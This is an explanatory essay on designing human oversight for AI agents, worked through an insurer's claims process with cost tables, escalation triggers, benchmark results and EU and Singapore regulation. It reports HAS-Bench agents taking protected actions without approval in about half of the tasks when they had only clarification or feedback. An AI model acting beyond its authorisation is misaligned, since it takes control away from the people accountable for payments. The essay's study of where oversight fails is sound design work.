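An officer reviews all 1,000 daily claims, but only 40 contain an error, so $7,680 of the $8,000 the insurer spends on review goes to claims without errors. If the insurer can predict which claims contain errors, it can pay for far fewer reviews and still catch most of the errors she would have caught.

### Reviewing the riskiest fifth

Suppose software ranks the claims by risk, and the riskiest 20% contain 70% of the errors. Those 200 claims contain 28 errors, one for every seven claims. At her usual catch rate of 60%, the officer finds about 17 of them, which saves $8,400. Her review costs $1,600, so the insurer gains $6,800 a day, compared with $4,000 if she reviews everything.

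| Claims reviewed per day | Errors caught | Cost of review | Cost of missed errors | Gain over no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 200 at random | 4.8 | $1,600 | $17,600 | $800 |
| Riskiest 200 | 16.8 | $1,600 | $11,600 | $6,800 |
| All 1,000 | 24 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The 800 low-risk claims contain 12 errors. Reviewing these claims would save $3,600 and cost $6,400, so the insurer is better off not reviewing them, even though about seven more errors get through each day. A policyholder underpaid because of one of those errors may disagree, since the $500 covers only the insurer's loss.

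The ranking doesn't have to be very good, because selective review beats full review as long as the riskiest fifth contains more than 47% of the errors. Selective review also breaks even if the officer's catch rate is 11%, compared with 40% for full review. Even the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its 1,053 testers would leave a gain of about $300 a day.

### What each trigger misses

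The insurer needs rules for when to call a person. ITmedia (2026), in a Japanese version of an article by the advisory firm Gartner, lists five triggers: low confidence, a protected subject, an action outside the agent's permissions, a value above a limit, and random sampling.

| Trigger | Example at the insurer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The damage-estimating agent rates its own estimate as uncertain | Errors that the agent makes confidently |
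| Protected subject | A complaint or a legal threat always goes to a person | Errors on ordinary subjects, and complaints that the software fails to recognise |
| Action outside permissions | The document agent tries to change a policyholder's bank details | Harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take |
| Value above a limit | The payment exceeds $10,000 | Errors on small claims, and large payments split into small ones |
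| Random sampling | A person checks 20 settled claims a day | Most individual errors |

Confident errors are the most serious gap, because designers most naturally rely on low confidence to find mistakes. If the damage-estimating agent uses an out-of-date price table, all its estimates are wrong, but nothing lowers its confidence. Suppose the insurer reviews the 200 claims on which its agents are least confident. If half of the 40 errors are on those claims, review gains $4,400 a day. If the agents are as confident when wrong as when right, the 200 claims contain only eight errors, and the gain falls to $800, the same as from reviewing a random sample.

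In *HAS-Bench*, the test suite for systems of people and agents, Claude Sonnet 4 had a simulated person to consult. It produced a final research proposal on 86.7% of 30 tasks, but none of its work passed. *HAS-Bench* attributes the failures to the model finishing too early without engaging its human partner, which a low-confidence trigger can't prevent when the agent is confident that it has finished.

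The remaining triggers don't depend on the agent's uncertainty, but each misses some errors. A $10,000 limit never applies to the burst-pipe claim's $2,400 payment. An agent with permission to pay claims can pay the wrong amount without exceeding its permissions. Lowering the limit or protecting more subjects catches some of these errors, but it also sends more correct claims to the officer.

Random sampling is the only one of the five triggers that doesn't require guessing where the errors are, so it can show whether the other four work. If the officer takes her daily sample of 20 from the 800 low-risk claims, she finds about nine errors in 50 working days. If that number rose sharply, the insurer would know that its ranking had stopped working.

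ITmedia also separates what triggers human involvement from the stage at which it happens. A person can approve an action beforehand, answer a question in the middle of a task, check a result before anyone receives it, or sample finished cases. The article suggests reserving prior approval for actions where a mistake would do more harm than the delay. Checking results before release works only if the system can reliably hold them back, which is possible for a letter to a policyholder but not for a message that an agent sends during a live chat.

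### Which part of the claim should a person judge?

A trigger usually sends the whole claim to a person, who may be needed for only part of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that chooses which parts of a case, called factors, to send. For a damage claim, the factors might be the cause, the repair price and the policyholder's cover.

An AI model scores every factor, and a person judges at most n of them. A statistical model then combines the AI's scores, A, with the person's judgements on the chosen set of factors, H<sub>S</sub>, to predict the outcome, Y. The objective is to choose the set S, and the prediction rule g, that make the average squared error as small as possible:

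minimise the average of (Y − g(A, H<sub>S</sub>))², with at most n factors in S

If the relationships are linear and the same factors go to a person in every case, the value of asking about a single factor has a simple form:

value of asking = (weight of the new information)² × (variance that the AI leaves unexplained)

To use the formula, an insurer has to estimate, for each factor, how much people's judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores can't predict and how strongly that unpredicted part affects the outcome. Both estimates require past claims on which people judged every factor.

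Suppose the cause of damage has a weight of 0.5 and an unexplained variance of 4, while the quality of the photographs has a weight of 0.1 and an unexplained variance of 9. Asking the officer about the cause is worth 0.5² × 4 = 1, and asking her about the photographs is worth 0.1² × 9 = 0.09, so she should judge the cause, even though the agents are worse at predicting her opinion of the photographs.

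The formula also shows why a large gap between the AI's estimates and a person's isn't a good reason to ask her. If an agent always estimates $200 too little, adding $200 easily corrects it. An agent that gives $2,700 for every ceiling may be closer on average, but its estimates don't show which ceilings cost more.

Tan and colleagues tested the model on 3,408 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and tried to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper. For the human input, they used an LLM to extract each reviewer's opinion of each aspect from the old reviews, so no reviewers took part in the experiment.

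When asked directly for a score from 1 to 10, GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 1.87 points. It would have accepted 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference rejected. A statistical model fitted to its scores on the ten aspects had an average error of about 0.70. The error was 0.481 with people's judgements on all ten aspects, and 0.475 with GPT-5-mini's scores plus people's judgements on only three.

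The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was, and how much it mattered. A fixed list of these three did as well as the formula, and a more flexible rule that chose aspects separately for each paper did slightly worse. Simpler ways of choosing performed badly. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly larger errors, and choosing by weight alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 tests. An insurer could use the formula once on old claims to write a short checklist, instead of running it on every new claim.

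The results are probably inflated, because the human judgements came from the same reviews as the scores they were meant to predict. When Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one reviewer and the score from the others, asking about three aspects recovered 88.7–94.5% of the possible improvement, compared with 93.5–97.8% before. They have not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

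The formula can miss rare but important subjects. Only 1.6–3.8% of reviews discussed ethics, so the extracted judgements on it hardly varied and the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such subjects to a person (the protected-subject trigger) and fully reviewing a random share of cases.

They also make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper no matter how many questions she answers. Similarly, if the insurer's officer spends two of her six minutes finding the policy and recalling the case, cutting her judgements by 70%, from ten to three, shortens the review by only 47%, to 3.2 minutes.

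### Six situations that need a person

The right kind of help depends on why the agents need it. *HAS-Bench* sorts 397 tasks in customer service, programming, research and bargaining into six situations. It allows three kinds of human input. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback corrects a draft or result, and control approves, blocks or takes over an action. These correspond roughly to the expert, the adviser and the judge, although taking over an action belongs to the agent role.

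In one experiment with GPT-4.1, the researchers switched these kinds of input on and off. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent had failed alone but completed with help. For authorisation, it shows the share in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

| Situation | Example at the insurer | Best single kind of input | Result with that input | Result with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
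| The person has a fact the agent lacks | When the stain first appeared | Clarification | 48% | 44% |
| An unstated requirement | The policyholder can't have builders in during the week | Clarification | 29% | 21% |
| An action needs authorisation | A $48,000 payment | Control | 100% | 97% |
| Several people must agree | A landlord and a tenant claim for the same flood | Feedback | 35% | 24% |
| A result needs repeated checking | A long repair specification | Feedback | 31% | 24% |
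| The goal changes during the task | The policyholder decides to sell the house | Feedback | 33% | 44% |

Combining all three kinds of input did worse than the best single kind in five of the six situations. Some of these percentages come from very few tasks, so the small gaps may be due to chance. The result for authorisation is much clearer. The agent stayed within its authority in only 51% of tasks with clarification alone and 54% with feedback alone. An agent that is allowed to ask questions therefore still needs a rule that stops it from acting without permission.

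The researchers also tested three levels of human authority from a five-level scale. At the lowest of the three, the agent worked alone. At the middle level, it could request any of the three kinds of input. At the highest, the person also volunteered information at a fixed point. Moving from the lowest level to the middle one raised the task completion rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. On the 35 tasks that needed authorisation, it raised the share completed without an unauthorised action by 26.9 points.

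The results behind these averages vary widely by task and model. GPT-4.1 rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, gained nothing overall because it couldn't use the help. The comparison also favours human participation in customer service, because the customer has information that an agent working alone never receives.

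More authority brought smaller gains and some new failures. At the higher level, GPT-4.1 completed 63.5% of programming tasks, up from 52.2%, and 70.0% of research tasks, up from 66.7%. Volunteered information turned 27 failed tasks into successes, but it also caused failures in 13 tasks that had succeeded at the middle level. In seven of these, the information came too early, and in the other six it was redundant or distracting.

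*HAS-Bench* measures cost mainly as the person's share of the steps, not in money or hours. Between the middle and higher levels, that share rose from 22% to 27% in programming and from 7% to 14% in research (another table in the paper gives starting points of 32% and 20%). The research tasks needed about twice the human share for an extra 3.3 points of success. GPT-4.1 simulated the person, so the results don't account for slow replies or fatigue.

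Changing the simulated person's personality moved the success rate by 21.8 points in programming, 33.4 in research and 63.0 in bargaining, although it hardly changed the person's share of the steps. An insurer that tests its system with one officer who is patient and well informed may therefore get quite different results when the rest of her department uses it.

### The four roles compared

The table collects the insurer's earlier figures. It splits the judge role in two because disputes and routine approvals have different costs and fail in different ways.

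| Role | Cost basis | Waiting time | What grows with volume | Main failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $6,000 for a procedure and $1,200 a month for upkeep | None for a written procedure | Live questions, if the procedure doesn't cover them | The procedure goes out of date | Rules that apply to many claims |
| Agent | $128 a site visit, including delay | 48 hours | Number of visits | An unclear brief or a needless visit | Physical work and tasks that legally need a person |
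| Adviser | $30 for a shared plan, or $3 for a single claim | None for a shared plan; a queue for a single claim | Number of separate plans | She misses a fault or spoils a correct plan | Plans that many claims share |
| Judge of disputes | $6 a dispute, including delay | 2 hours | Number of disputes | She picks the better argument, and never sees errors that the agents share | Disputes where she can check the evidence |
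| Judge of approvals | $8 a claim, including delay | 2 hours | Number of claims reviewed | She approves errors without noticing | Risky or irreversible actions |

At 1,000 claims a day, the expert role is the cheapest to start with, because the insurer can use one procedure for every claim. But the roles don't fully replace one another, since a procedure can't measure damp, and a surveyor can't authorise a $48,000 payment unless the insurer gives her that power.

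#### How much does an error cost?

For ordinary claims, the preferred combination depends on the loss per error. Suppose the procedure halves the errors from 40 a day to 20 and costs $84 a day, including upkeep and the initial $6,000 spread over 250 working days. Suppose also that the riskiest fifth of claims still contains 70% of the remaining errors, and that the officer still catches 60% of the errors in the claims she reviews. The table gives the total daily cost of errors, review and the procedure.

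| Arrangement | $50 per error | $500 per error | $5,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human role | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Procedure only | **$1,084** | $10,084 | $100,084 |
| Procedure, and review of the riskiest fifth | $2,264 | **$7,484** | $59,684 |
| Procedure, and review of every claim | $8,484 | $12,084 | **$48,084** |

Reviewing the riskiest fifth of claims breaks even when each error costs about $190, and reviewing every claim breaks even at about $1,780. The procedure is worthwhile in all three columns.

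#### How long can the claim wait?

A deadline can rule out a role whatever it would save.

| Longest permitted delay | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| None | Write procedures and shared plans beforehand, and check samples afterwards |
| One hour | Also approve payments and settle disputes, if the queue is short |
| One day | Also answer questions that need some reading |
| Three days | Also visit the house |

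If each error cost $5,000 but payments could not wait, the insurer would have to rely on the procedure alone, which by the figures above would cost $52,000 a day more than full review. A firm in that position has good reason to make payments reversible, for instance by holding the money for an hour before it leaves the account.

Even when delay is allowed, it can be expensive. If an hour's wait cost $10 instead of $1, each two-hour review would cost $26. Reviewing the riskiest fifth would then cost $5,200 a day and save only $4,200 once the procedure was in place, so the procedure alone would be the better choice. The insurer could reverse that result with more staff. Three officers sharing a queue of 25 claims an hour would decide each one in about 14 minutes on average. Their daily wages and the cost of waiting would total about $1,920, less than half of the $4,200 their reviews would save.

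### When work grows faster than the number of reviewers

The table assumes the insurer can find enough officers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that ran short of reviewers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

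The company reached its goal in the tenth month, but each reviewer's load doubled. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

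Reviewers still approved about half of all pull requests without any comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before, so silent approvals absorbed most of the extra load. Even so, after adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month.

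The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, nor did the number of bug fixes that followed AI-written changes. This could mean that AI review replaced human review without much harm, or that the lost human reviews had caught few serious defects. The damage may also not have appeared yet, and He and colleagues could not measure security incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The study covers only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories.

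In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported more and larger pull requests, some of poor quality, whose authors took too little responsibility for them. They said this could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

The same growth would make full review impossible at the insurer. If claims grew 3.1-fold, about 388 would arrive each hour. If the number of officers grew 1.5-fold, from 13 to 20, they could review at most 200 an hour. The riskiest fifth of claims would come to about 78 an hour, which nine officers could handle. An insurer that insists on full review without hiring more people will probably still get an approval for every claim, but officers will have barely looked at many of them.

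He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. An insurer that does this decides which claims go unreviewed, rather than letting that depend on how busy its reviewers are.

### What regulators require

A company can't choose the cheapest arrangement if the law requires a different one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. They must also be made aware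 of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under Article 14, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A person doesn't have to approve every action, so a person on the loop can be enough in some cases. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

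These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The insurance uses on that list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. A system that settles home claims would probably fall outside it, although other rules on insurance and automated decisions could still apply.

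Singapore's rules for finance cover more systems. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The requirements on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes the draft, which listed human oversight among the controls an institution should apply throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk.

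MAS has also published a more detailed proposal for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. SAFR has four parts: a record of what each agent is and what it may do, a store of the rules that apply to it, software that checks every proposed action against those rules, and a log of the decisions. The software can allow an action, allow it but flag it for review, or pause it, among other outcomes.

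This design resembles the permission and value triggers, so it can also miss a payment of the wrong amount. SAFR is voluntary for now. Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

### Is a signature worth its cost?

The case for mandatory human review rests on accountability as well as accuracy. A policyholder whose claim is refused should be able to reach someone who can explain and reverse the decision. An agent can't be sued, dismissed or called before a regulator. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, the founder of an AI advisory firm, argues that a company should name the person responsible and let them stop the process without penalty. He would require a person to make the final decision in regulatory, ethical and legal matters, but not in routine work such as routing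 parcels.

A name on a form doesn't make anyone responsible in practice. Fern Halper, an industry analyst also interviewed by TechTarget, distinguishes people who reason about the work from people who look at the output and click "approve". If the insurer's officer spends 20 seconds on each claim and catches 5% of the errors, her review saves $1 a claim but costs 33 cents in labour and $2 in delay, so the insurer loses $1,330 a day. Its records would still show a human decision on every claim, which could mislead an auditor, and the officer could take the blame for errors she had no real chance of finding.

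Halper also warns that people lose knowledge of a process when agents do most of it. Junior staff who never settle ordinary claims may not learn enough to handle the difficult ones agents pass on. Selective review could make this worse, because officers would see only unusual cases. The random sample of ordinary claims offers some practice, although 20 claims a day shared among several people isn't much.

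According to the opinion piece in The Business Times, a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, but a bank should be able to explain which risk it controls. That is a reasonable test for mandatory review. It supports having a person decide on refusals, which can leave a family without a habitable home, and on large payments that the insurer can't recover. It gives much less support to requiring a signature on every $300 payment, since the insurer can correct those later and hold a named manager responsible for the rules that govern them.

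If the agents propose 50 refusals a day, having a person decide each one costs $400 a day at the usual $8 per decision. The insurer can justify that expense even if the reviewer seldom changes the result, provided the reviewer has the file, enough time to read it and the power to overrule the agents.
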